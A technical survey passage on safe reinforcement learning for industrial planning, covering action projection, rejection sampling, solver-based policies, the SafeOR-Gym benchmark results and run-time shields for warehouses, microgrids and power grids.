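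Clipping each quantity separately is not enough when several quantities share a limit. Suppose the warehouse holds two products, A and B, which share the 40 free units, and the policy proposes 40 of A and 20 of B. Either order would fit alone, but together they need 60 units. Projection finds the feasible pair closest to the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this as an optimisation problem, here in the notation of the earlier sections:

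$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde a-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s,\tilde a)\le 0 .$$

The proposed action is a, the executed action is ã, and h is zero or negative when the action is permitted in state s. If h is linear in the action, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle well. In the warehouse, projection takes 10 units off each order, leaving 30 of A and 10 of B. This is the closest feasible plan, but if A earns much more than B, ordering 40 of A and none of B would be more profitable.

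Markgraf and colleagues assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted actions is also permitted. Each proposed action then has only one closest permitted action. The assumption fails for a generator that must either stay off or produce between 50 and 100 megawatts, where a proposal of 25 megawatts is equally close to 0 and 50.

The program can apply the projection outside the network, as if it were part of the controlled system, or as the network's final layer. A differentiable constraint layer also calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one, so training can pass gradients through the correction to the rest of the network.

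Sometimes the set of permitted actions has to be learned from data. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) added a constraint layer to a policy that plans simulated air strikes. The layer uses a learned risk model to determine which plans it permits, and standing down is always an option. The target was a violation rate of at most 5% in each of five scenarios. An unconstrained policy violated a limit in 44% of test missions. The policy with the layer was the only one of seven learners whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, but it still violated a limit in 4% of its training missions. The warehouse mask, by contrast, blocks every overflow from the start because it uses a known rule.

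### How repair distorts learning

Projection can turn different proposed orders into the same executed order, which Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. For example, proposals of 40 and 20, 35 and 15, and 50 and 30 all become 30 and 10. Because the results are identical, the learner cannot use them to determine which proposal is closest to a good plan.

Suppose the most profitable order is 15 of each product, and the policy currently proposes 40 of A and 20 of B. The policy should reduce the total, but proposing slightly less of both doesn't change the executed order. Shifting units from A to B does, and profits improve until the policy proposes 30 of each and the program executes 20 of each. That is the best order that fills the warehouse, and the policy stays there because a small cut to both proposals still has no effect.

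The two ways of applying the projection lose this information at different points. When projection is part of the plant, the learner estimates a value for every proposal, and an accurate estimate stays the same when both proposals rise equally. An inaccurate estimate may change slightly and help by accident. With a constraint layer, the projection's derivative makes the gradient zero in that direction. Raising A's proposal by 1 raises A's executed order by a half and lowers B's by a half, while raising both proposals by 1 changes neither order.

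In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more harm with constraint layers than with projection in the plant, but with suitable remedies the layers performed as well or better. The two arrangements produce identical updates when the policy is stochastic and the learner estimates only state values.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning altogether if, early in training, the filter maps much of the action range to the same executed action. The learner then estimates that its proposed actions have no effect on the result, so the policy stops changing.

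The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The proposal of 40 and 20 is 10 units off in each product, which gives a squared distance of 200, while 35 and 15 gives 50. Training therefore favours proposals closer to the permitted set. Engineers still have to choose the size of the penalty, as with the overflow penalty in the previous section, but a bad choice here slows learning without letting an infeasible order through.

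Another remedy is to learn from the executed actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy to imitate the actions that the filter allowed, giving more weight to those with better results. The goal is a policy that can eventually run without the filter. But the policy only approximates the actions it imitates, so safety is no longer guaranteed once the filter is removed.

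### Drawing again

*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) avoids most repairs by sampling actions from the policy until one is feasible, then executing it. Checking an action against the limits takes much less computation than solving a quadratic programme, and the method also works when the permitted set is not convex.

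The weakness is that an untrained policy may almost never propose a feasible action. If it draws the orders for A and B evenly between 0 and 60, about 22% of pairs fit into the 40 free units. If ten products share the space, only about one proposal in 200 million fits.

Hung and colleagues therefore make rejection part of the learning problem. A rejected action leaves the state unchanged and earns a fixed penalty, so the policy learns to propose feasible actions more often. They prove that the best policy for the original problem is also the best for this modified one. The change removes the aliasing between feasible and infeasible proposals, which no longer lead to the same result. But all infeasible proposals receive the same penalty, however far they are from the permitted set, so the penalty alone doesn't indicate which direction would bring a proposal closer to it.

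In a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 150 bikes, 77% of the actions the trained policy proposed were feasible, compared with 13% and 31% for two projection-based methods. Across the test problems, the method generally solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programmes than its competitors. It still solved some, because Hung and colleagues used projection as a last step for every method in testing, so that each executed action respected the limits.

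### Letting a solver make the plan

A policy can also output prices, priorities or targets instead of final actions, and a solver uses them to compute a plan that stays within the limits.

Suppose each supplier can deliver at most 30 units, and the warehouse can take 40 in total. The policy uses the season, recent sales and other factors that the solver's equations leave out to assign a value of 3 to each unit of product A and 2 to each unit of product B. The solver then orders 30 of A and 10 of B, the combination with the highest total value within the limits. If the policy assigns B the higher value, the solver orders 10 of A and 30 of B. Even an untrained policy cannot make the solver exceed a limit in its equations, although it can make the solver order the wrong product. Inventory systems can use a price on warehouse space in the same way.

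The policy can instead make the discrete decisions and leave the continuous ones to the solver. *Learning to Solve Orienteering Problem with Time Windows and Variable Profits* (2026) does this for a traveller who chooses which customers to visit and how long to spend with each. The policy picks the route, and a mask rules out any customer whose time window would close before the traveller arrived or who is too far away for the traveller to return on time. A linear programme then finds the most profitable visit lengths for that route, but it cannot change the route, so a bad choice by the policy remains in the plan.

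Fixing some decisions in advance, as in the earlier generator study, speeds up the solver but can leave it without a feasible solution. If the policy wrongly keeps too many generators off, the rest may be unable to meet demand.

Running a solver during training can be very slow. If training needs 10 million decisions, as it did for the simpler robots in the previous section, a solver that takes 10 milliseconds per decision needs 28 hours on one processor. At a minute per decision, which a large generator schedule might require, it needs 19 years. To reduce this time, engineers can run many solvers in parallel, use a simpler model in training, or train the policy on the solver's past plans.

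The solver can also make learning harder. In the two-product example, any value above 2 for A gives the same plan, so the policy learns nothing from most small changes. But lowering the value from 2.1 to 1.9 moves 20 units from A to B. This is action aliasing again, with prices instead of proposed orders.

The solver guarantees feasibility only if its equations match the real system. The warehouse solver assumes that customers will take at least 10 units. If nobody buys on a public holiday, an order of 40 brings the stock to 110, which is over the limit, even though the solver classed the plan as feasible. A mask or projection based on the same assumption would fail in the same way.

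The policy can correct such an error only when the solver allows orders that are too large. If the policy receives a penalty for real overflows, it can learn to set lower order targets before holidays. But if customers always take at least 20 units, the warehouse could safely order 50, and the solver will still order no more than 40, whatever target the policy sets.

Sometimes no action is feasible. If a delivery error leaves 115 units in the warehouse, it could still hold 105 at the end of the day, over the limit, even if nothing is ordered. A mask would remove every order, and the solver would find no feasible plan. Engineers have to decide in advance how the program should handle this case. For example, it could let the solver exceed the limit with a large penalty, or switch to a fallback controller.

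## Eight algorithms tested on nine industrial problems

Researchers developed most of the violation-budget algorithms on simulated robots that steer around hazards, where a small change in an action usually has a small effect. Small changes can matter more in plant scheduling, which involves on-off choices, minimum batch sizes and machines that stay busy for hours. Effects can also be delayed, so a shortage today may come from a batch that nobody started last week. *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that every method it compared fell short of near-perfect safety on the harder tasks of the robot suite Safety Gymnasium, but even a perfect score there would be little evidence that a method would be safe in a refinery.

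Ramanujam and colleagues built SafeOR-Gym to test the same algorithms on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The 2025 version tested five algorithms, and the version that Ramanujam and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 tested eight. Every simulator reports cost separately from reward, so the algorithms in OmniSafe, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, can run on it directly. The nine problems, with the sizes used in the tests, are:

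1. **Resource task network:** choose batch sizes in a small chemical plant over 30 periods.
2. **State task network:** schedule the same plant, but also assign each task to a machine.
3. **Unit commitment:** switch five generators on and off and set their output for 24 hours.
4. **Expansion planning:** decide where and when to build generators and power lines in five regions over ten periods.
5. **Blending:** mix two source streams in four blenders over six periods to meet quality limits.
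6. **Inventory:** place orders on eleven supply routes for 30 days.
7. **Grid storage:** run three generators and three batteries for 24 hours while one power line is switched off because of wildfire risk.
8. **Maintenance scheduling:** decide when to run and when to service three compressors over 30 days.
9. **Air separation:** produce liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon hour by hour for a week to meet daily demand.

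### A chemical plant, step by step

The resource task network treats everything in the plant as a resource, including the machines. A task removes its machine from the available resources when it starts and returns it when it finishes. The test plant has three raw materials, two intermediates, two products, three tasks and three machines.

The state holds the stock of every resource, the outputs due from batches in progress, and the demand for each product up to the end of the episode. The action is one number a between −1 and 1 for each task, which the simulator converts into a proposed batch size:

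$$b^{\text{prop}}=V_{\min}+\frac{a+1}{2}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

Suppose a task has a minimum batch of 20 and a maximum of 100, and each unit of output needs half a unit of material A and half a unit of material B. An action of 0 proposes a batch of 60. If the plant has 30 units of A and 10 of B, it has enough A for 60 but enough B for only 20, so the simulator reduces the batch to 20. With 9 units of B, the plant could make only 18, which is below the minimum, so the simulator cancels the batch. It also cancels any batch whose machine is busy.

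This repair checks each task separately, so two tasks that use the same intermediate can together take more of it than the plant has, just as two products could overfill the warehouse when the program clipped each order separately. According to the published equations, the simulator then records a violation, resets the stock to its minimum and lets both batches go ahead, even though the plant doesn't have enough material for them.

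The cost in each period is

$$C=N_{\text{low}}+N_{\text{high}}+N_{\text{busy}}+w\sum_i\big|b_i^{\text{run}}-b_i^{\text{prop}}\big| .$$

The first term counts intermediates and products below their minimum stock, the second counts resources above their maximum, and the third counts tasks started on unavailable machines. The last term is the sum of the differences between proposed and executed batch sizes, multiplied by a weight w. Reducing a batch from 60 to 20 gives a penalty of 40w, and cancelling it gives a penalty of 60w.

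The reward is sales revenue minus utilities, raw-material purchases and a penalty of 1.5 times the price for each unit of unmet demand. If a raw material runs out, the simulated plant buys more, so the shortage is an expense. The plant cannot buy intermediates, so running out of one is a violation.

Under the conversion formula, the lowest action in the example, −1, proposes a batch of 20, so the agent can hardly choose to leave a machine idle. While the machine is busy with an earlier batch, the agent keeps proposing new ones, and each cancellation adds at least 20w to the cost. In a plant with such minimum batches, part of the cost would therefore come from the formula rather than the policy.

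### Scores against the solver's plan

Four of the algorithms are familiar from the section on violation budgets: CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and OnCRPO, a version of the objective-switching rule CRPO. TRPOLag combines a Lagrange multiplier with a trust region. DDPGLag, SACLag and SACPID reuse stored experience. The first two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and SACPID adjusts its penalty with a PID controller.

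After training, the researchers ran each policy for ten episodes and compared its average reward with that of an optimal plan, computed by a solver that enforces every constraint. A policy counted as feasible if its average cost was at most 25, and as "reasonably optimal" if its reward was also within 35% of the solver's. The table gives the best feasible policy for each problem with a published optimum. Negative rewards are expenses.

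| Problem | Solver's reward | Best feasible learned reward | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | TRPOLag | 4% |
| Unit commitment | −197,258 | −218,334 | TRPOLag | 11% |
| Expansion planning | −268 | −298 | OnCRPO | 11% |
| Grid storage | −54,173 | −68,691 | SACLag | 27% |
| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,599 | OnCRPO | 33% |
| Blending | 1,800 | none (lowest cost 180) | – | – |
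| Resource task network | 364 | none (lowest cost 71) | – | – |
| State task network | 364 | none (lowest cost 71) | – | – |

Grid storage passed only because of SACLag, which the first version did not include. The best of the original five algorithms had expenses 67% above the optimum.

On the blending problem, six algorithms earned at most 0.04, compared with the solver's 1,800, and still broke the limits. SACLag earned 524, but its constraint cost was 33,597. On both task networks, every algorithm lost money, while the solver made a profit.

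A reward above the solver's suggests that an algorithm has broken the limits, since the solver has already found the best plan that respects them. In expansion planning, spending was 19 under DDPGLag and 268 under the optimal plan, but DDPGLag had a cost of 689,140 because cost in that problem includes unmet electricity demand.

TRPOLag did best overall. The main comparison has eight cases, because it includes maintenance twice, once with fixed and once with random failure times. TRPOLag was feasible in five cases and reasonably optimal in three, the most of any algorithm. CPO was feasible in four and reasonably optimal in two. TRPOLag was Pareto-efficient in seven cases, meaning that no other algorithm did better on reward or cost without doing worse on the other.

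Pareto efficiency alone is a poor guide to safety because a policy that ignores the limits can easily earn the highest reward. SACPID was Pareto-efficient in three cases, but its average violation cost was above 8,000 in all of them. The researchers' combined score for reward and violations still ranked it best in one case. On maintenance with fixed failure times, SACPID and SACLag both had expenses of 274, against the optimal 1,222, and a violation cost of 11,461. Both frequently left demand unmet and maintenance overdue.

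TRPOLag lost its lead in the tests outside the main comparison. In a unit commitment problem with five generators on a four-node network, OnCRPO met every limit and spent 313,897. TRPOLag stayed within the cost budget but spent 76% more. OnCRPO also came first in expansion planning. In air separation, no algorithm came close to the cost budget, and FOCOPS had the lowest cost at 11,748.

### When training and evaluation disagreed

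Engineers often judge a training run by its last few episodes. Ramanujam and colleagues checked whether this was reliable by comparing the final training results with those from the ten evaluation episodes. In the first version, they flagged differences larger than both 100 and 30% of the training result.

P3O had the most trouble among the first five algorithms, with flagged differences on inventory, maintenance, blending and expansion planning. The difference can be favourable, as on inventory, where P3O's evaluation cost was zero, so its cost at the end of training must have been above 100. The researchers suggest that P3O's penalty adapts too slowly, or unstably, where the line between feasible and infeasible actions is sharp. For DDPGLag and SACLag, they blame the stored experience, which comes from older policies and may give a poor estimate of the current policy's cost.

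Air separation is the most worrying case. During training, CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO reduced storage violations to about nine per episode, while FOCOPS levelled off at 16 or 17. In evaluation, FOCOPS had the lowest cost of the four, at 11,748, while the others had costs between 16,019 and 25,563. The training measure counts violations and the evaluation cost also reflects their size, but anyone choosing among the four from the training curves would still have picked an algorithm that did worse in evaluation.

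In the same problem, fixing one violation caused another. At first the agents produced too much and overfilled the tanks. They began to miss the daily demand only after about 150 rounds of training, when they had learned to produce less.

### Why the hardest problems defeated every algorithm

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to the shape of the permitted set. A small change in an action can make a feasible plan infeasible, so the gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, can point the policy in the wrong direction. In the example above, one missing unit of material B reduced the batch from 20 to zero.

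On-off decisions have the same property. The maintenance agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each compressor, and the simulator rounds it. Raising the number from 0.30 to 0.45 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the compressor out of service.

Yet several algorithms coped with maintenance and unit commitment, so sudden jumps can't be the whole explanation. The researchers name the long delays in the task networks as a second cause. To sell a product, the plant must first make the intermediate, wait for it, and then have the right machine free for the next task. The agent may not learn that a batch size was bad until several periods later, after many other decisions have affected the result.

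Blending is difficult for a different reason. A blender may receive material or discharge it, but doing some of each at the same time breaks the rules. Neural-network policies often produce such mixed actions as they shift gradually from one action to another. The quality limits are also nonlinear, because a blend's quality depends on both the amounts and the qualities of its inputs, and earlier decisions determined some of those qualities.

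Adding all violations into one cost makes it harder to see when an algorithm satisfies one constraint but keeps violating another. In the blending problem, CPO, TRPOLag and OnCRPO quickly eliminated stock violations, which would have looked like success to an engineer watching only the stock levels, but their violations of the fill-or-empty rule rose and stayed high.

Insufficient training may also have contributed. On the same cloud machine, the algorithms trained for 7 to 21 minutes on the resource task network, compared with 3.7 to 9.2 hours on single-node unit commitment. Ramanujam and colleagues describe learning on the task networks as slow, so longer runs might have produced better scores. Four algorithms with quite different update rules finished at a cost of exactly 71 on the resource task network, which suggests that something in the simulator, perhaps the difficulty of leaving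 machines idle, sets a lower limit on the cost.

### How much a pass is worth

A 35% gap is very wide for an industrial planner. The learned inventory policy passed while earning a third less than the optimum. A far simpler rule, which places a fixed-size order whenever the stock on hand and on order falls to a set level, earned 10,949, only 2.8% below the optimum and 44% more than the best learned policy. A second rule, which orders enough to return to a target level, earned 7,610, matching the best learned policy. Ramanujam and colleagues give only the rewards of these rules, not their violation costs, so the comparison is incomplete, but it is still hard to see why a company would choose the learned policy.

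The cost threshold is also difficult to interpret, because a cost of 25 means something different in each problem. In the robot benchmarks, a threshold of 25 allows one unsafe step in 40. An episode of the resource task network has only 30 periods, so the same threshold would allow a violation in most of them. In other problems, the cost depends on the size of the violation and a penalty factor, and for interrupted maintenance it grows exponentially with the number of days left.

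Some of the cost comes from invalid actions that the simulator corrects. If the unit commitment agent tries to stop a generator too early, the simulator keeps it running and adds a cost for the attempt. A high cost from such attempts shows that the policy relies on the correction, but not that it would damage a generator while the correction is in place.

The instances are also small. The unit commitment problem has five generators, compared with 51 in the benchmark that Pramita and O'Sullivan used. Most of the problems are deterministic, with demand and prices known in advance, so a solver can find the exact optimum. Uncertainty is the usual argument for learning, and without it an operator would run the solver instead.

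The failures are therefore more informative than the passes. Demand is fixed in the resource task network, so a policy could succeed by memorising a single 30-period schedule, but none of the eight algorithms did. A pass does not show that the policy could handle different demand. Ten evaluation episodes add little in a deterministic problem, because a policy that does not randomise repeats the same episode each time.

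Averages over varied conditions can also mislead, as they did on the double pendulum. In the air missions that Bagci and colleagues simulated, a learner trained on the average could stay within its violation budget overall and still violate constraints at almost four times the allowed rate in one scenario.

Ramanujam and colleagues present SafeOR-Gym as a diagnostic study and suggest adding uncertainty and multiple interacting agents. They also recommend methods that enforce limits while choosing the action, and methods that combine learning with solvers. The eight algorithms they tested had only the simulators' simple repairs to rely on, so the poor scores are evidence against learning from a violation budget alone, not against policies that use a solver for part of the plan.

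### OR-Gym, SustainGym and a newer inventory test

At least two libraries turned operations problems into learning tasks before SafeOR-Gym. OR-Gym, from 2020, covers classic problems such as packing a knapsack, planning a salesman's route and managing a supply chain. According to its description, *or-gym*, the library aims to bring reinforcement learning to operations researchers, with problems they can solve by learning or by traditional methods. SustainGym, from 2023, covers energy problems such as charging electric cars and scheduling work in data centres, including cases where conditions change after training.

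Both suites handle limits differently from SafeOR-Gym, according to the comparison by Ramanujam and colleagues. They clip simple quantities to their bounds and subtract a penalty from the reward for more complex violations. Algorithms such as CPO need a cost signal separate from the reward, so they cannot run on either suite without changes. The results also depend on the size of each penalty.

SafeOR-Gym also clips and penalises, but it adds the separate cost for limits its designers consider critical. They choose these limits inconsistently, since they treat unmet electricity demand as an expense in unit commitment but as a violation in expansion planning.

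The suites are of broadly similar size. An average observation contains 86 numbers in SafeOR-Gym, 242 in OR-Gym and 79 in SustainGym. Ramanujam and colleagues argue that SafeOR-Gym is harder because some of its constraints are nonlinear and nonconvex, while those in the other two are mostly linear or convex. They add that simple rules typically violate SafeOR-Gym's constraints. The reorder rule's 2.8% gap makes that doubtful for inventory, though nobody has yet reported whether the rule violates the constraints there.

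Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, extend the OR-Gym inventory problem to test whether learned policies can handle different scenarios without retraining for each one, which SafeOR-Gym does not test. Their default network has the same layout as SafeOR-Gym's, with eleven ordering routes. They test this network and a simpler supply chain in 22 main scenarios that vary demand, the treatment of shortages and the information available.

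Among the methods without knowledge of the future, stochastic programming, which plans for many possible demand paths at once, performed best. It had a model of demand and needed much more computing time per decision than the learned policies. The best learned policy used a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of past observations, and made decisions quickly. Policies trained to imitate good decisions did well while demand was steady and worse when it shifted.

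These results do not replace the SafeOR-Gym scores, because the tests measure different things. In *gym-invmgmt*, the simulator reduces every order to what the supplier can deliver and gives the agent no separate violation budget. Barati and Hu also warn that rankings can change with the network's shape, the demand pattern and the information each method has about future demand.

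## Run-time shields and fallback controllers

So far, each warehouse order has arrived the same evening, so a program could prevent an overflow by checking one evening ahead. Suppose orders now arrive the following evening. This morning's stock is 70, and the 40 units the manager ordered yesterday arrive tonight. If customers take only 10 units today, tonight's stock will be 70 − 10 + 40 = 100, exactly at the limit. Today's order doesn't arrive until tomorrow night, so a check of tonight's stock would allow an order of any size.

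The overflow comes a day later. If customers again take only 10 units, tomorrow's stock is 90 plus today's order, so any order above 10 can break the limit. An order of 20 overflows the warehouse with probability 1/16, and an order of 40 with probability 6/16. By tomorrow morning the goods are already on the road, and a new decision can change only the following night's stock.

A *shield* is a separate run-time component that uses a model of the system to catch unsafe actions before the system carries them out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. They compute the shield in advance from rules such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The calculation assumes that the environment always makes the worst move the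 model allows, and the shield permits only actions after which the controller can still keep to the rules forever. The model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real system might do. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions, which works like a mask, or replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen.

Computing a shield in advance means checking every possible state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proposed checking only the state the system is about to enter.

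### Recoverable states

Predictive shielding needs a fallback controller, which in the warehouse can be the rule "order nothing". It also needs an *invariant set*, a set of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. In the warehouse, this set contains every stock level up to 100 with no goods on the way.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can bring the system from there into the invariant set without breaking a limit. To make this precise, start from state s₀ and let the fallback π_b choose every action:

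$$s_{k+1}=f\big(s_k,\pi_b(s_k),w_k\big).$$

Here f is the model and w is a disturbance, such as the day's demand. The state s₀ is recoverable within N steps if, for every sequence of disturbances the model allows, the system reaches the invariant set by step N and stays within its limits until then.

At each step, the shield does the following:

1. Simulate the policy's proposed action under worst-case conditions.
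2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback for up to N steps, again under worst-case conditions.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without breaking a limit, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback's action instead.

If the warehouse policy proposes an order of 20, the simulation gives a stock of 100 tonight and 110 tomorrow, so the shield orders nothing. If customers then take 30 units today, tomorrow starts with 80 units in stock and no delivery due that night, so the shield will allow an order of up to 40. The policy regains control as soon as its proposals pass the check.

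It follows by induction that a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever actions the policy proposes. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the proposed action passes the check, the next state is also recoverable. If the action fails, the fallback takes the next step of a route that leads safely to the invariant set, so the next state is still recoverable.

Bastani's version assumes a perfect model without random disturbances, so one simulated run is enough to check an action. One run is also enough in the warehouse, because the lowest demand is always the worst case for overflow. In many systems no single run is the worst, for example when gusts can push a vehicle either way. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate many runs with random disturbances and fit a box around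 the states reached at each step. The action passes if every box lies within the limits and the last one lies within the invariant set. The result holds only with high probability, and there is a further small chance that the sampled runs were unrepresentative.

Bastani tested the original method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on 200-step runs. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the policy alone almost never kept the pole within its permitted angle, while the shielded policy always did. On the shorter runs, the unshielded policy was also safe and travelled further than the shielded one.

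### Shielded controller units in a remote microgrid

A real plant has many limits, on different machines and over different periods, so a single shield for all of them is hard to design and check. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé et al., 2026) divides the work among a hierarchy of small shields. Its example is a village off the main grid that gets its electricity from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel-burning generators.

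Each shielded controller unit combines a shield with a digital twin of the equipment below it. The units sit on three levels:

- **Each generator** has its own unit. A generator needs 3 minutes to warm up, during which it produces 100 kilowatts (kW), and 5 minutes to cool down, during which it produces nothing. Once on, it must run for at least 30 minutes, normally at 120 to 400 kW, with another 40 kW for emergencies. Its average output over the last 48 hours of operation must stay below 70% of the normal maximum.
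- **The generator orchestrator** sits above them. It starts and stops the generators in a fixed order and makes them share the load equally. The fixed order allows the existing rule-based controller to take over if necessary. The **battery** and the **wind turbine** have units on this level too. The battery's unit keeps the charge between 10% and 90%, or above 5% in an emergency, while the turbine has no limits to enforce.
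- **The microgrid unit** at the top keeps supply equal to demand in every minute. A shortage counts as a critical failure.

Each minute, the agent decides only whether to start a generator, stop one or change nothing, and how fast to charge or discharge the battery. The top unit works out the rest, using wind before fuel and overriding the battery setting if the turbine and generators cannot match the demand.

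Stopping a generator requires looking ahead, because the generator may then need 5 minutes to cool down and 3 to warm up again, and it cannot provide normal power during those 8 minutes. Before passing on any generator command, the top unit therefore simulates 9 minutes, applying the agent's command in the first minute and the fallback command, "start", in each of the next eight.

The simulation covers two scenarios. In the first, demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind power falls towards its historical minimum, both at the fastest rate on record, while the battery discharges at full power. The equipment may use its emergency reserves. In the second, demand and wind stay constant, but the equipment cannot use its reserves, which discourages the agent from relying on them in ordinary conditions. If either scenario ends in a shortage, the shield changes "stop" to "no change",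 or "no change" to "start".

The first scenario assumes a full discharge because the shield cannot predict the agent's next command to the battery. Nine minutes at the maximum 600 kW would use about 14% of the battery's capacity, which could leave little for the minutes when the village needs it most. The agent receives forecasts of demand and wind for the next 7.5 hours, but the shield does not use them. A poor forecast can therefore lead the agent to waste fuel, but it does not weaken the protection against a shortage.

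Nekoei and colleagues tested the system in a simulation built on a year of real demand and wind data from remote microgrids. They trained the agent with ten random seeds, each for 100,000 one-minute steps, or about 69 simulated days. The test covered 100 days, the first ten of each month from February to November.

The shielded agents used 24% less fuel than a rule now in industrial use, with similar battery wear. That rule always keeps one generator running, which burns at least 40 litres an hour, while the agents can save fuel by switching both generators off on windy days. The researchers also ran simple policies behind the same shields, including one that chose its actions at random. All the fully shielded policies kept the village supplied and stayed within the limits, but the random one performed poorly on both fuel and wear, so the savings came from learning rather than from the shield.

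The study also included a Lagrangian agent, which was trained with an adjustable penalty for shortages and generator overloads, as described in the section on violation budgets. It learned to avoid violations but used more fuel than the shielded agent. An agent that trained and ran without the 9-minute check, with a fixed penalty for shortages, also used more fuel than the shielded agent and sometimes left demand unmet.

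The guarantee assumes that the digital twins are accurate and that each local shield is correct. In the simulation, the twins had the exact state of every device, so the test did not cover sensor errors or generators that behave differently from their models. The worst-case scenario also depends on past extremes. If these came from the same year as the test data, no test day could have exceeded them. Training episodes started at random times of the year, and Nekoei and colleagues do not mention excluding the test days, so the agents may have trained on some of them. Battery wear is in arbitrary units that would need calibrating against a real battery.

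I find the division of labour more convincing than the fuel figure. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, had already built a single shield for a similar microgrid. It projected unsafe actions onto a permitted set, calculated backwards from the states the grid had to reach. Nekoei and colleagues accept that this worked without much loss of performance, but argue that a single shield is harder to design when many limits interact. With separate units, an engineer can check the battery rule without reading the generator rules. The higher units contain copies of the twins below them, so the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of levels, though with three levels one step took under 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor.

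### Penalties for triggering the shield

Nekoei and colleagues penalised an agent whenever the shield had to intervene, so that it would learn to behave well by itself, but this made the agent worse. To avoid the penalty, it kept the generators on for longer and charged the battery more. The best agent trained with the shield in place and no penalty for interventions.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. They prove that the best policy for the filtered system, when run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. Training can therefore leave out the penalty and concentrate on reward. *FAITH* (2026) takes this approach for high-dimensional systems, training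 the policy through the filter with no safety term in its reward.

The microgrid shield is stricter than a perfect filter, because it rejects some commands that would be safe in all but the most extreme weather. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the microgrid agent found the best safe policy, but it does give a reason to train with the shield that will be used in operation. A policy trained without the shield may keep proposing the same blocked action, so that control switches back and forth between the policy and the fallback, a pattern Oh et al. call "chattering".

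Penalties can still be useful in other designs. The projection methods in the section on infeasible actions benefited from a penalty based on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which the agent can use to learn which direction to move. A fixed penalty for each intervention doesn't provide that information. Nekoei and colleagues also suspect that their penalty was hard for the agent to predict, since it depended on the result of a 9-minute simulation.

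### A shielded agent for transmission grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a shield to keep power lines from overloading after a fault. A learned policy chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line, which redirects power through the others. The shield simulates the chosen action one step ahead and replaces it with "do nothing" if any line would carry more than 98% of its thermal limit.

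Malik trained the policy on a small grid in the Grid2Op simulator, then tested it on that grid with a forced line outage and on a much larger grid without retraining. Runs lasted up to 200 steps. A peak loading above 1 means a line exceeded its limit.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Single policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
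| Small grid, line outage | Single policy, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two-level agent, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Single policy, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level agent, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level agent, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Adding a shield to the single policy tripled its survival time after an outage, but the lines still exceeded their limits. Malik describes these limits as hard invariants, but this result shows they were not. After an outage, a line may already be overloaded, and the "do nothing" action does not relieve it. The shield also never checks whether the grid can recover afterwards, the same weakness as the warehouse check that looked only at tonight's stock. Malik names longer look-ahead as future work, particularly for overloads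 that spread with a delay.

The two-level agent did much better on the small grid. There was only one veto in every four runs, so the improvement came mostly from the agent's choice of actions. On the large grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, and the full system's peak loading was only 0.01 lower than the unshielded single policy's. The large-grid test was too easy to support Malik's conclusion that a single learned policy is insufficient for grid control.

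The paper's main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but its appendix describes the "do nothing" rule, and the two give different loading thresholds. The figures section still contains an instruction to insert the charts. I would treat the numbers as preliminary until someone repeats the experiments.

### The price of caution

A fallback usually does not take the task into account. In the two-day warehouse example, the shield replaces an order of 20 with no order, although an order of 10 would have been safe. Over many days, such replacements leave shelves emptier than the limit requires.

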